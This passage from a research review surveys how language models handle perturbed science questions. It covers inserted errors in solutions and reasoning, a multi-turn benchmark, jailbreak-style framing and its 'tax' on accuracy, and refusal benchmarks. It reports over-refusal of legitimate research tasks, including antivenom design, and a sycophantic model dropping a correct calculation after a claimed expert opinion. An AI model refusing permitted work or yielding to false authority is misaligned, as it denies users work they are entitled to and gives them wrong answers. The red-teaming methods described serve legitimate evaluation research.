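The paper's main example has a similar problem. A woman who takes phenelzine, an antidepressant, develops a severe headache after a wine tasting, and the model must choose what is most likely to be elevated. The answer is blood pressure, because the drug can interact dangerously with some wines and foods. The attack replaces the option "creatine phosphokinase" with "parathyroid hormone". But the woman in the question also has a significant vitamin D deficiency, which commonly raises parathyroid hormone. Blood pressure is still the better answer in an emergency, but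 parathyroid hormone is far more defensible than the option it replaced.

Another example is a clear failure by the model. The question asks which drugs to add for a man with chest pain on exertion, and the model correctly chose metoprolol and a statin. The attack then replaced metoprolol with N-acetylglucosamine, an amino sugar, in a different option. The model switched to a third option, although the attack had changed neither that option nor the correct one.

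JSL-MedLM3-8B, the most accurate model in the table, was the only one that failed about twice as often with close names as with random ones. It may have lacked the detailed knowledge to separate similar diseases, or it may have picked replacements that were partly right. A clinician would have to review the successful attacks to tell which explanation is right.

### Edits to one part of the prompt

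In *Are All Prompt Components Value-Neutral?*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) asked which part of a prompt is most fragile. They divided prompts into a role ("You are a medical expert"), a directive that states the task, additional information, an output format and examples, and edited one part at a time. Of their four datasets, only PubMedQA contains biomedical questions; the others cover translation, password strength and programming.

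The table shows how often GPT-4o, a 2024 model, failed on the PubMedQA prompts. In the control, the edits changed none of the meaningful parts.

| Part edited | Special characters added | Synonyms | Words deleted | Sentences rewritten | Whole part deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | 56.0% | 52.0% | 59.5% | 50.0% | 77.5% |
| Additional information | 46.0% | 43.0% | 47.5% | 45.0% | 52.5% |
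| Role | 46.0% | 40.0% | 42.5% | 46.0% | 42.5% |
| Output format | 45.0% | 46.0% | 45.5% | 48.0% | 47.0% |
| Examples | 45.5% | 43.5% | 42.0% | 47.5% | 46.0% |
| Control | 44.0% | 43.5% | 43.0% | 48.5% | 52.5% |

Zheng and colleagues call these figures attack success rates, but they divide the failures by all the questions, including those the model would have got wrong anyway. The useful number is therefore the difference from the control. The directive exceeds its control by up to 25 points, and no other part does so by more than 4.5 points.

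The 25-point effect comes from deleting the directive. Without it, the prompt doesn't specify the task, so this isn't a failure of robustness. The 12-point effect of adding special characters to the directive is better evidence of such a failure, since a reader could still follow the instruction.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that changes of meaning do more harm than surface changes, but in GPT-4o's results for the biomedical directive, special characters did slightly more harm than synonyms or rewriting. The control failures also limit what the experiment can show. The PubMedQA prompt they illustrate has a yes or no answer, so guessing would fail half the time, and GPT-4o's failure rate in the control was already close to that.

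Zheng and colleagues select edits by perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model, rather than querying a model until it fails. They say that this filter keeps the prompts plausible, but it retains the 20% whose perplexity rose most, which are the least natural. The failure rates in their main comparison come from these prompts, so they don't show how often models fail on ordinary editing mistakes.

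### Training on attacked examples

In adversarial training, developers add attacked inputs to the training data, together with the correct answers. Moradi and Samwald tried this in 2021 on four small biomedical models, one of which was BioBERT, with 110 million parameters. They trained each model separately for five tasks, including answering research questions from PubMedQA. On average, character attacks lowered the models' scores by 21 points and word attacks lowered them by 18.9.

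They then trained the models again on a mixture of clean and attacked examples. Scores under attack rose by an average of 11.3 points, a little over half of the typical loss, and scores on clean data also rose, by 2.4 points. However, these models needed separate training for each task and are very different from the general models that people now ask questions.

In a newer study, *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations*, Ming, Menke and colleagues (2026) changed the topic of a text instead of searching for harmful words. They studied a model that labels articles by type, such as "randomised controlled trial" or "case report". A trial is still a trial if it concerns bladder cancer instead of colorectal cancer, so they used a medical database to swap diseases, drugs and genes without changing the correct label. In the hardest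 test, they replaced every such term they had identified and added random word changes.

They compared two remedies, masking and domain-adversarial training. Masking replaces the medical terms in half of the training articles with markers for their type, such as "disorder", so that the model has to rely on words like "randomised". Domain-adversarial training adds a second classifier that predicts the article's topic, and the main model is trained to make that prediction harder. Despite its name, this method uses no attacked examples.

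| Training | Attack success rate | F1 on clean articles | F1 on edited articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.41% | 0.668 | 0.573 |
| Masking | 20.55% | 0.668 | 0.601 |
| Domain-adversarial | 25.31% | 0.671 | 0.576 |
| Both | 19.94% | 0.671 | 0.604 |

F1 combines the share of assigned labels that are right with the share of right labels that the model assigns. Nearly all of the gain came from masking. The attack success rate may be lower partly because the model assigns more labels, since the rate counts only correct labels that disappear. The combined training did lead to more wrong labels, but the higher F1 on edited articles shows that this isn't the whole explanation. When Ming and colleagues masked every training article instead of half, F1 fell on both clean and edited articles.

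Neither study tests a current general model that answers science questions. Masking wouldn't carry over easily to such a model, because the answer to a chemistry question usually depends on the compound, whereas a study's design doesn't depend on the disease it concerns. Training on attacked questions would be the more natural choice for chemistry. To measure the benefit, a developer would have to run the search again on the retrained model, because the training has already covered the weaknesses that the old attacks exploit.

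## Errors inserted into partial solutions and multi-step work

The attacks described so far change what a model reads before it starts solving a problem. Researchers can also leave the question unchanged and insert an error into a partial solution. This is a different test because later steps use the results of earlier ones. The ethanol question, for example, takes three steps.

1. 46 g of ethanol is one mole.
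2. One mole of ethanol yields two moles of carbon dioxide.
3. Two moles of carbon dioxide weigh 88 g.

If a researcher changes step 2 to "one mole of carbon dioxide" and asks a model to continue, the model may correct the error, ignore the given steps and solve the problem from scratch, or build on the error and answer 44 g. The first two responses both end in 88 g, so a correct final answer doesn't show that the model detected the error. An error can also take effect later than the step where it appears. For example, a wrong molar mass for carbon dioxide in step 1 wouldn't affect the work until step 3.

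### One altered formula in a physics solution

Qiu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *PHYBench*, collected 500 original physics problems whose answers are formulas. To test robustness, they cut off a correct solution partway, altered one expression in it and asked models to continue.

The problem they show asks for the temperature of the Martian atmosphere at height *h*, given how its density changes with height. The solution balances pressure against gravity, so it needs the strength of gravity at that height:

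*g*(*h*) = *GM* / (*R* + *h*)²

Here *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* the mass of Mars and *R* its radius. With the correct formula, the temperature falls with height, in proportion to 1/(*R* + *h*). Without the square, the derivation gives the same temperature at every height, and without the *h*, it gives a temperature that rises with height. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers.

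| Partial solution | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini | o4-mini | o1-preview | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 97 | 98 | 83 | 94 | 66 |
| Correct | 100 | 98 | 98 | 89 | 81 | 93 |
| Square missing: *GM*/(*R* + *h*) | 93 | 64 | 88 | 55 | 9 | 0 |
| Minus for plus: *GM*/(*R* − *h*)² | 95 | 39 | 85 | 70 | 15 | 97 |
| Both of these: *GM*/(*R* − *h*) | 100 | 99 | 97 | 72 | 70 | 73 |
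| *h* missing: *GM*/*R*² | 78 | 37 | 73 | 34 | 10 | 0 |
| *h* and square missing: *GM*/*R* | 95 | 78 | 90 | 54 | 14 | 0 |
| Pressure equation divides by *g* instead of multiplying | 100 | 94 | 95 | 90 | 83 | 12 |

A seventh model, GPT-4o, solved the original only 4% of the time, so its score could hardly fall. For the others, the fair baseline is the score with a correct partial solution. Adding one raised DeepSeek-V3's score by 27 points and lowered o1-preview's by 13.

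DeepSeek-R1 did better when an alteration made the units wrong. It scored between 64% and 99% on the four alterations that do this, and 39% and 37% on the two that keep the units right. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to R1 checking units and limiting cases, as it did in its written reasoning. They call this "pseudo-genuine" reasoning because the model doesn't work from the meaning of altitude. That label seems harsh, since physicists check units for the same purpose, but the check does miss errors like the missing *h*. Not every model did better when the units were wrong. For example, o4-mini did better with the wrong sign than with the missing square.

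Two of the paper's summary claims don't match its table. Qiu and colleagues write that Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed within 8 points, but it scored 22 points lower with *h* missing than with a correct partial solution. They also describe models without reasoning training as highly vulnerable to every alteration, yet DeepSeek-V3 scored 97% when given the wrong sign.

A model can identify an inserted error and still give a wrong final answer. In one published response, the model identifies the missing square but then hesitates because the user asked it to continue from the given steps. In another, it raises the possibility that the formula is an intended approximation. Omitting *h* would be reasonable near a planet's surface, where physicists often treat gravity as constant, but it is wrong here because the problem's density formula covers great heights.

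All six alterations change the same derivation, so the percentages are apparently shares of repeated runs on a single problem. They don't estimate how often a model misses errors in physics generally, and newer models have replaced all seven.

### Errors inside a model's own reasoning

*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, February 2026) interrupted models in the middle of their own correct reasoning and found much better recovery. The study tested nine open-weight reasoning models with at most 32 billion parameters. Its science part has 231 problems from SciBench and JEEBench, a collection of Indian entrance exam questions. Every model had already solved all 231.

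The researchers cut each piece of reasoning at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length and made one of seven changes there.

- Harmless changes: another model adds a correct step, or paraphrases everything written so far.
- Noise: random characters make the last step unreadable, or a Wikipedia paragraph replaces it.
- Misleading changes: another model adds a wrong step or an invented fact, or the opening of an unrelated train of thought replaces the last step.

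The model then continued eight times from the changed text. A problem counted as a success if at least five of the eight answers were correct.

On the science problems, most models stayed close to a perfect score after every change. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst. The paper shows the science scores only in charts, but it gives figures for repeated errors on its logic problems. QwQ-32B was right 99.8% of the time after one wrong step and 99.1% after five wrong steps separated by paragraphs of its own reasoning. The smallest model fell from 63.4% to 45.6%.

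Models reason for longer when recovering from inserted text. QwQ-32B's reasoning became 16% longer on average after a wrong step and 167% longer after a Wikipedia paragraph. The models typically expressed doubt at first, with phrases such as "Wait, no", and returned to their normal level of doubt within about five sentences.

Von Recum and colleagues conclude that doubt is central to recovery. Paraphrasing removed most of the doubtful phrases and also lowered accuracy on mathematics problems, which supports this conclusion. A more direct test, which added the word "Wait" after the inserted text in logic problems, gives narrower support. It raised the success rate by as much as 20.5 points when the inserted text was an unrelated train of thought, but by only about 1 point when it was a wrong step or an invented fact. Most models already recovered from nearly all the wrong steps, so there was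 less room for improvement.

These results and the 37% for DeepSeek-R1 come from very different designs.

| | Altered physics solution | Interrupted reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the partial solution | The researchers | The model itself |
| Where the model finds it | In an earlier reply in the conversation | In its own unfinished reasoning |
| Extent of the error | One wrong formula, carried through three equations | Usually one step, after correct ones |
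| Problems | Apparently one | 231 that every model had solved |
| Score | Share of correct answers | Share of problems with at least 5 of 8 answers correct |

A model that continues the altered physics solution has to either use the wrong formula or go back and replace it. A model that continues the interrupted reasoning still has the correct steps from before the error, and it does not have to use an invented fact.

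The scoring method also affects the results. A model that was right 90% of the time on every problem would have a 99.5% chance of getting at least five of eight answers right on each one, so its score under a majority standard would look almost perfect. By that standard, DeepSeek-R1 would pass four of the six alterations in the physics solution.

It is also unclear how much science the study tested. The published instructions for generating the misleading text are addressed to "an evil mathematician" and call for a false mathematical statement. If von Recum and colleagues used the same instructions for the science problems, many of the inserted errors may have been false mathematics rather than false physics or chemistry.

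### Thirteen changes to a long conversation

In *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (preprint, September 2026), Lyu, Ma and colleagues tested more recent models on work spread over a whole conversation. Their benchmark, SciARP, has 620 problems in physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics, taken from GPQA, SciBench, OlympiadBench (competition problems) and BixBench (analyses of biological data).

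A language model split each problem's solution into 3 to 13 turns, and human reviewers checked the result. One GPQA question about a chain of organic reactions became 12 turns, with the product from one turn often serving as the starting material for the next. The researchers changed one turn, then ran each tested model three times through the original conversation and three times through the changed one. The tested model wrote all its own replies, so its later work could build on the change or correct it.

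The 13 types of change fall into four stages of problem solving. The table gives an example of each from the appendix and the average drop in task accuracy across eight models.

| Stage | Change | Example | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Terminology | "Nucleon number" for "mass number" | 5.2 |
| Understanding | Units | An electron's mass in grams instead of kilograms | 5.5 |
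| Understanding | Symbols | *r* and *h* swap meanings partway | 5.6 |
| Understanding | Omitted condition | No reference value for carbon dating | 21.5 |
| Evidence | False premise | The sign of a gene's change in activity is reversed | 25.6 |
| Evidence | False citation | A study supposedly found 6.12 where the data show 4.80 | 11.2 |
| Evidence | Altered data | One row of a table has the wrong label | 44.5 |
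| Evidence | Conflicting sources | A summary disagrees with the patient records | 5.7 |
| Reasoning | Inconsistent step | A worksheet doubles an earlier result | 51.4 |
| Reasoning | Correlation as cause | A question assumes that an uncontrolled experiment proves a cause | 66.7 |
| Reasoning | Wrong method | A note suggests Pythagoras' theorem for an unsuitable triangle | 34.0 |
| Conclusion | Hidden uncertainty | A report form has no field for the confidence interval | 9.7 |
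| Conclusion | Authority | Experts supposedly prefer a wrong travel time to Mars | 53.4 |

The eight models were GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Lyu and colleagues scored them on four measures.

- Task accuracy is the share of tasks in which the final answer matches the original reference answer and the solution as a whole is scientifically valid.
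- Information correctness is the share of turns in which the facts, values and other information that the model uses or produces are correct.
- Task progression is the share of turns in which the model completes the current step and supplies what the next one needs.
- Reasoning validity is the share of turns in which the result is correct and follows from valid reasoning.

The last three measures start at the changed turn. If that is turn *t* of *T*, a task's score is

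(number of turns that pass) / (*T* − *t* + 1)

and the researchers average these scores over all tasks. They score the same turns of the clean conversation for comparison.

### A wavelength a thousand times too short

In one six-turn example, the task is to find the wavelength of an electron moving at 1% of the speed of light. The wavelength is Planck's constant divided by the electron's momentum.

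1. The model calculates the speed correctly, as 2.998 × 10⁶ m/s.
2. It correctly decides that it can ignore relativity and multiply mass by speed to get the momentum.
3. The changed turn gives the electron's mass as 9.109 × 10⁻²⁸ g instead of 9.109 × 10⁻³¹ kg. The two are equal, but the model multiplies without converting grams to kilograms. Its momentum is 1,000 times too large.
4. It divides Planck's constant by this momentum and gets 2.43 × 10⁻¹³ m, which is 1,000 times too short.
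5. The user asks for the wavelength in picometres and for a check of the unit conversion. The model correctly converts its result to 0.243 pm, but checks only that conversion and not the one it skipped.
6. It reports 0.243 pm. The correct answer is 243 pm.

Four turns count here, the third to the sixth. The model did what each one asked, so it could score 4 out of 4 for task progression, but it would score 0 out of 4 for both information correctness and reasoning validity. Comparing the result with the first turn would have exposed the error, because an electron with that momentum moves at 99.5% of the speed of light, not 1%.

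Failures like this were uncommon, since changed units cost only 5.5 points on average. Lyu and colleagues don't name the model in the example.

### Average losses by stage

| Stage | Task accuracy | Information correctness | Task progression | Reasoning validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 9.4 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| Evidence | 21.7 | 3.8 | 1.2 | 6.2 |
| Reasoning | 50.7 | 14.5 | 22.8 | 29.5 |
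| Conclusion | 31.5 | 22.4 | 17.5 | 31.7 |

Changes to the evidence lowered task accuracy by an average of 21.7 points but task progression by only 1.2. Lyu and colleagues call this silent failure, because the model keeps working while its results become unreliable. A user who checked only whether each step got done would miss the problem. The two drops aren't on the same scale, though, because one wrong turn can fail a whole task but lowers a turn-based score by only a fraction.

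The stage averages also depend on which changes the researchers put in each stage. The 31.5-point drop for conclusions is the average of a 9.7-point drop and a 53.4-point drop. Excluding the omitted-conditions change would reduce the average drop for understanding from 9.4 points to 5.4.

### When the original answer may no longer be the right one

The researchers score every changed task against the original answer, even when the change has removed or altered information that the answer depends on.

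In the carbon-dating example, the clean version gives an activity of 15.3 decays per minute for living wood and 2.4 for the fossil, so the fossil is about 15,400 years old. The changed version leaves out the 15.3. The model assumes 15.0 and gets 15,200 years, which is only 1% lower and would pass the 5% tolerance that Ran and colleagues used. A careful scientist would ask for the missing value or state the assumption clearly. The change is meant to test whether a model recognises the gap, but a model that did so and declined to give an age would fail on task accuracy, while one that remembered the published problem could pass.

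Altered data raise the same difficulty. In the example, a table lists genetic variants in two groups, and the question asks how much more often one group has variants that alter a protein. The true difference is 22.8 percentage points. After the researchers relabel one row, the correct answer from the table becomes 6.1. A model could catch the error only if something else in the input contradicted the new label. Altered data caused a loss of 44.5 points, compared with 11.2 when the original data stayed in view beside a false citation and 5.7 when they stayed beside a conflicting summary. Much of the loss for altered data may therefore come from models reasoning correctly from the false data they were given.

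In the example of an inconsistent step, a worksheet records twice the value that the model has just derived, and the user tells the model to use the recorded value. The best response is to point out the conflict. A model that uses the recorded value gets the wrong answer, though it does follow the user's instruction.

The largest loss, 66.7 points, is the hardest to interpret. In the example, bacteria lose their resistance to an antibiotic after a chemical treatment, in a single experiment with no control. In the changed turn, the model is asked what causal effect this demonstrates, and the correct answer is none. On this type of change, Claude Sonnet 5's reasoning validity barely fell, from 92.0% to 91.5%, but its task progression fell by 62 points and its task accuracy by 64. We would expect these scores if the model correctly said that no effect had been shown and the judges decided that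 it hadn't completed the step. Other models did reason worse, including Gemini 3.7 Flash, which lost 53 points of reasoning validity.

The authority and wrong-method examples are better evidence of real failure, because the model has everything it needs to reject the change. In the authority example, the model has calculated that a trip to Mars takes 259 days, half the period of the spacecraft's orbit. After reading a note with the claim that senior experts use the full period, it changes its answer to 519 days. This resembles the sycophancy found in short dialogues, except that the model abandons a calculation it has already written out.

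### Delayed failure and recovery

Lyu and colleagues timed each failure by the first turn at which the changed conversation scored worse than the clean one on any of the three turn-based measures. New terminology took effect immediately in 94% of cases. But 74% of failures from false citations and 58% of those from altered data appeared at least two turns after the change, when the model used the information, so a test that checked only the next reply would have missed them.

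Of the effects that spread beyond the turn where they first appeared, 82.9% were still present at the end. This figure excludes errors that affected only one turn, so it isn't the share of all errors that persisted.

The script may also make recovery harder than it would be in practice, because the user's turns are fixed in advance and nobody supplies a missing value if the model asks for it. Some of the apparent lasting effects may be random variation, which the researchers could estimate by comparing their repeated clean runs.

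The low recovery rate is hard to compare with the near-perfect recovery from interrupted reasoning. In the interrupted-reasoning tests, the model was still reasoning and only had to reach the right final answer. In SciARP, the error is already in a finished reply, and at each new turn the model is asked to give the next step rather than to review earlier ones.

Von Recum and colleagues also found that early interruptions did more harm than late ones, whereas several changes in SciARP did more harm when they came late. Lyu and colleagues suggest that a late change leaves the model less time to correct itself. The average loss from a wrong method rose from 30.6 points for early changes to 37.3 for late ones, but without Gemini 3.7 Flash it rose only from 28.8 to 31.9.

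Repeating an error makes recovery less likely. Where the researchers could insert the same type of change more than once, the loss rose from 59.2 points with one inconsistent step to 76.2 with three. The loss from a wrong method rose from 44.8 to 72.5 points.

### Comparing the models, and the judge

Claude Opus 5 had the smallest average loss of task accuracy in three stages: 4.3 points for understanding, 15.4 for evidence and 43.3 for reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest loss for conclusions, at 23.1 points. The model with the smaller loss didn't always score higher. With new terminology, Opus lost only 0.7 points and scored 81.0%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro lost 4.8 points and scored 89.9%.

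Lyu and colleagues argue that a higher score on clean tasks doesn't guarantee robustness, and the results with false premises support this. GPT-5.6 scored 96.4% on the clean tasks and Opus 89.1%, but with false premises GPT-5.6 fell to 65.4% and Opus only to 72.2%. GPT-5.6's larger loss can't be due only to its higher starting point, because it ended up below Opus.

Opus was also the automatic judge for every model, including itself. The evaluators didn't know which model had written a reply, and two human annotators scored the work independently. A turn or task passed only if both Opus and the humans passed it. Opus therefore couldn't pass its own bad answers on its own, but it could still fail other models' good ones. Its clean scores were among the lowest on many tasks, which doesn't suggest obvious favouritism.

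Counting every disagreement between judges as a failure could also inflate the losses. If judges disagree more often about conversations that contain an error, the changed versions will lose points for that reason alone. The paper doesn't report how often Opus and the humans agreed, so the size of this effect is unknown. Another team would need to repeat the experiment with a different judge to estimate it.

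### No separate results for each science

The appendices break the results down by model, type of change, position and number of changes, but not by scientific field. They also don't give the number of tasks for each type of change, so SciARP can't show whether models recover better in physics than in chemistry or biology.

The mix of sciences may affect the comparison between stages. All four appendix examples of changed evidence are analyses of biological data, while the examples of changed units, symbols and methods come from physics and mathematics. Each model's clean scores are almost identical across the four evidence changes, so these changes probably share one set of tasks, which differs from the sets used for the other stages.

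The choice of tasks affects the results. A single question that treats correlation as cause lowered scores by 66.7 points in the main test but by 87.7 on the tasks chosen for the repetition test. Some of the gap between evidence and reasoning could therefore be a gap between biology and the other subjects. Lyu and colleagues could check this by splitting their existing results by subject.

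## Jailbreak-style framing, refusals and the quality of the answer

The experiments so far scored answers as right or wrong. A model may also refuse to answer when a question sounds dangerous, and a single accuracy score can hide whether it answered correctly, answered incorrectly or refused. Suppose a model gets 100 chemistry questions, some about toxic compounds, first in plain wording and then with jailbreak-style framing.

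| Outcome | Plain wording | With framing |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 20 | 5 |
| Right | 72 | 76 |
| Wrong | 8 | 19 |
| Accuracy on all 100 questions | 72% | 76% |
| Accuracy on the questions it answered | 90% | 80% |

Over all 100 questions, the framing seems to raise accuracy by 4 points, but among the questions the model answered, accuracy fell by 10 points. That second comparison isn't quite fair either, because the model answered 15 more questions with the framing, and those may be harder than the rest. The fairest comparison uses only the questions it answered both times.

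Framing can change whether a model answers a question without changing its knowledge of the subject. Some refusals come from the provider's filters rather than the model. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) describes such filters, which screen prompts and outputs. If one of them blocks a question about snake venom, the refusal is no evidence of the model's knowledge of venom.

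A robust model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, however the user phrases them. A test needs both kinds of request, because a model that refused everything would pass a test made up only of harmful ones.

### Accuracy under jailbreak-style framing

It is hard to tell whether framing damages the answers to truly harmful requests, because grading them takes expertise and there is usually no version of the model without refusals to compare against. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) avoided both problems by using three methods to make models refuse questions that they would normally answer and that have known answers. The questions were 1,000 multiple-choice biosecurity questions from the WMDP test, 1,000 school mathematics problems and a set of competition problems.

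- They instructed the model not to answer questions on the topic.
- They trained it further on examples of refusals.
- They had another model reword mathematics problems around a sinister subject while keeping the numbers. A control version used unicorns and magic potions instead, to check whether odd wording alone caused errors.

They then applied eight jailbreak methods and calculated two scores:

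success rate = questions answered / all questions

jailbreak tax = (*B* − *J*) / *B*

Here *B* is the original model's accuracy before it learned to refuse, and *J* is its accuracy on the questions it answered under the framing. The tax is a relative drop that leaves refusals out. (The text describes a success as a correct answer, but *J* would then always be 100%, so the formula must count any answer in the required format.)

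Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024, originally solved 93.9% of the school mathematics problems. The most damaging method lowered this to roughly 8%, a relative loss, or "tax", of about 91%. Other methods reduced accuracy by almost nothing. Directly reversing the artificial refusals restored the original accuracy in both mathematics and biology, so the model still had the knowledge and the losses came from particular framings.

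In biology, too, some methods lowered accuracy and others largely preserved it. The size of the tax isn't comparable between the two subjects, because the biology questions have four options. Llama 3.1 70B had a baseline accuracy of 79.2% on them, so the tax would be only 68% even if a framing reduced the model to guessing. The tax can also make a method look better or worse than it is if the method rarely gets an answer. One method got answers to fewer than 20% of the biology questions, and its *J* covers only those, while *B* covers all 1,000.

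Jailbreaks did not consistently reduce accuracy more on harder problems. The most damaging method removed more than 80% of the model's accuracy on the hardest competition problems, but it removed a larger share on school problems.

The sinister mathematics problems tested the existing refusals of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that is also now obsolete. It refused 92.8% of them. Some methods got it to answer more than 99%, with accuracy losses of up to 26%. The 26% figure is uncertain because the researchers kept only problems whose unicorn version the model had solved, and it may have solved some by luck. An appendix gives the model's accuracy on the unicorn problems as 56.5%, so it is also unclear whether the baseline was measured before or after this selection.

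Nikolić and colleagues found a similar loss of accuracy in Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and concluded that more capable models don't lose less. In a newer study, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic reached the opposite conclusion. They applied 28 framings to five Claude models on GPQA Diamond and four biology benchmarks. Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy (20.4 percentage points), while Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7% (7.1 points).

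The relative loss, averaged over the models, was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on the biology part of WMDP. Zhu and colleagues link this difference to reasoning. Letting the models reason raised their accuracy on unframed questions by 25 points on GPQA Diamond but by only 1 point on WMDP, which mostly tests recall. They call the pattern suggestive because they had only five benchmarks, which also differ in subject and question length.

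Zhu and colleagues divide the correct answers by all the questions, so a refusal counts as an error, whereas Nikolić and colleagues exclude refusals. Some of the loss in Zhu and colleagues' newer study may therefore come from unwillingness to answer. The loss could also be understated, because they tried ten ways of asking for the answer under each framing and kept the best score. That makes the loss look smaller unless the baseline is also the best of ten.

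Opus 4.6 lost only 2% of its accuracy under the strongest framing tested in the paper. The paper advises developers not to assume that a jailbroken model will be too inaccurate to be dangerous. Anthropic has since replaced Opus 4.6, and if the trend toward smaller losses has continued, newer models lose even less.

### Benchmarks that score refusals

SciSafeEval, the 2024 benchmark described in the first section, was an early attempt to measure safety across several sciences. Its tasks involve molecules, proteins and genomes as well as ordinary text, according to *SAFER* (2025).

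*SoSBench* (2025) contains 3,000 hazardous requests, derived from laws and regulations, in chemistry, biology, medicine, pharmacology, physics and psychology. According to the paper, earlier safety benchmarks either required little scientific knowledge or used relatively low-risk prompts, such as multiple-choice questions about hazards. It tested 26 models and found that open models specialised in a scientific field were noticeably weak at refusing harmful requests.

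High refusal rates on one test may not carry over to another. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that o4-mini and two Llama models refused every request in a set of explicitly harmful questions, while several of the models it tested refused few of the more realistic biology requests from SoSBench. Because the two sets contain different requests, this doesn't show how rewording a request affects a model's response.

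*SafeSci*, a newer collection of 250,000 items, separates safety knowledge from risk. Warning a student that a compound is toxic requires safety knowledge, so a test that treated such knowledge as dangerous would penalise useful answers.

For *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), fifteen experts wrote 398 biology requests that models should refuse for general users and 144 that they should answer. The researchers put each request to 52 models ten times. They recorded a refusal if the provider's software reported a block. Otherwise, three language models voted on whether the response contained the specific information requested, and the vote was unanimous about 96% of the time.

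The models refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of the harmful requests. Most answered more than 98% of the 144 harmless ones, but the most cautious models answered fewer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the most harmful requests and answered the fewest harmless ones (76.3%, equivalent to refusing 34). These 34 refusals were concentrated in the 60 harmless questions written to be close to the boundary with harmful ones, such as general questions about viruses or biosafety. If all 34 had been in that group, the model would have refused more than half of it.

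Refusal rates also changed when Marshall and colleagues repeated the test with the same wording on four models in July 2026, weeks after the first run.

| Model | Harmful requests refused, first run | July run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

Their answer rates on harmless requests changed by at most about 2 points. Gemini's refusals came from the model in the first run and almost entirely from the provider's filter in July. A researcher who tested plain wording in May and a jailbreak-style framing in July could easily mistake a change in the filter for an effect of the framing, so both versions need to be tested on the same day.

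BioTIER doesn't measure whether a model responds consistently when a request is reworded. Its requests vary in tone, length and directness, but they aren't different wordings of the same request. The study also didn't test jailbreaks. The harmless requests tend to be shorter and more conceptual than the harmful ones, so a model could tell many of them apart by style. Rewriting each request in several styles would show how much style affects the model's responses.

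### Legitimate questions that models refuse

Over-refusal, the refusal of a legitimate request, can occur even with ordinary questions. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) includes an example in which some models refuse a user's request for a study plan in synthetic biology.

The problem is much larger in research tasks that a model carries out with software tools. Wintermute and colleagues tested 16 combinations of model and tool software on 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 invented tasks with a hazard that only analysis of the attached data reveals. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. One routine task is to design molecules that bind to a snake toxin, as in antivenom research,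 and the word "toxin" alone could trigger a filter.

Filters caused most of the refusals. With GPT-5.5, the provider's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself refused another 4%.

Wintermute and colleagues suspect that surface vocabulary triggers refusals of both routine and hazardous tasks, because combinations that refused many of one also refused many of the other (the correlation was 0.91). But a provider that was stricter about biology would produce the same correlation. The higher refusal rate on routine tasks is better evidence, though the two sets contain different work. A direct test would present the same routine task with and without the alarming words, keeping its meaning the same.

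Wintermute and colleagues also asked the models to judge whether each task was acceptable rather than carry it out. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly identified between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hazardous tasks, compared with 13% when asked to carry them out. The researchers take this as a preliminary sign that reasoning helps. However, GPT-5.5's refusals of routine tasks also rose, from 4% to 20%. Part of the gain may therefore come from a greater tendency to flag tasks of every kind, much as models called science questions flawed when asked to look for flaws.

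In chemistry, over-refusal can depend on the notation used for a compound. *Benchmark for Assessing Olfactory Perception of Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models know which compounds have a smell. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to answer for two hazardous compounds, although knowing whether a poison can be smelled helps protect people. For one of them, it refused under one notation and answered correctly under another. Its predecessor and the models from other developers answered for both compounds. The case is small, but it clearly shows that rewording a question without changing its meaning can affect whether a model is willing to answer, even when it knows the answer.

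The refusals counted as wrong answers, which lowered Opus 4.6's score on that task by two points. According to the paper, safety filters had similarly lowered scores on toxicity questions in ChemBench, an earlier chemistry benchmark. On GPQA Diamond, two refusals would lower a score by 1 percentage point, more than the gap between some of the leading models.

Researchers count refusals in different ways, and each way answers a different question.

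| Treatment of refusals | Example | What the score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | The smell questions | How often a user gets a correct answer |
| Leave them out | The jailbreak tax | How accurate the answers are when the model gives one |
| Report both | SafeMol | Willingness and quality separately |

*SafeMol* (2026) trains a model to refuse harmful requests about a molecule while answering legitimate ones about the same molecule, so the model can't decide whether to refuse just by recognising a dangerous compound. The paper's main quality scores include refused requests, which may understate the quality of the answers, so it also gives scores that exclude them. The molecules in wrongly refused requests weren't especially similar to the hazardous ones in the training data, which suggests that chemical resemblance isn't the main cause of these refusals.

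Wintermute and colleagues got no usable output from about 10% of their 5,136 runs and counted these as not refused. If some of them were blocked without a recognisable message, the true refusal rates are higher than reported.

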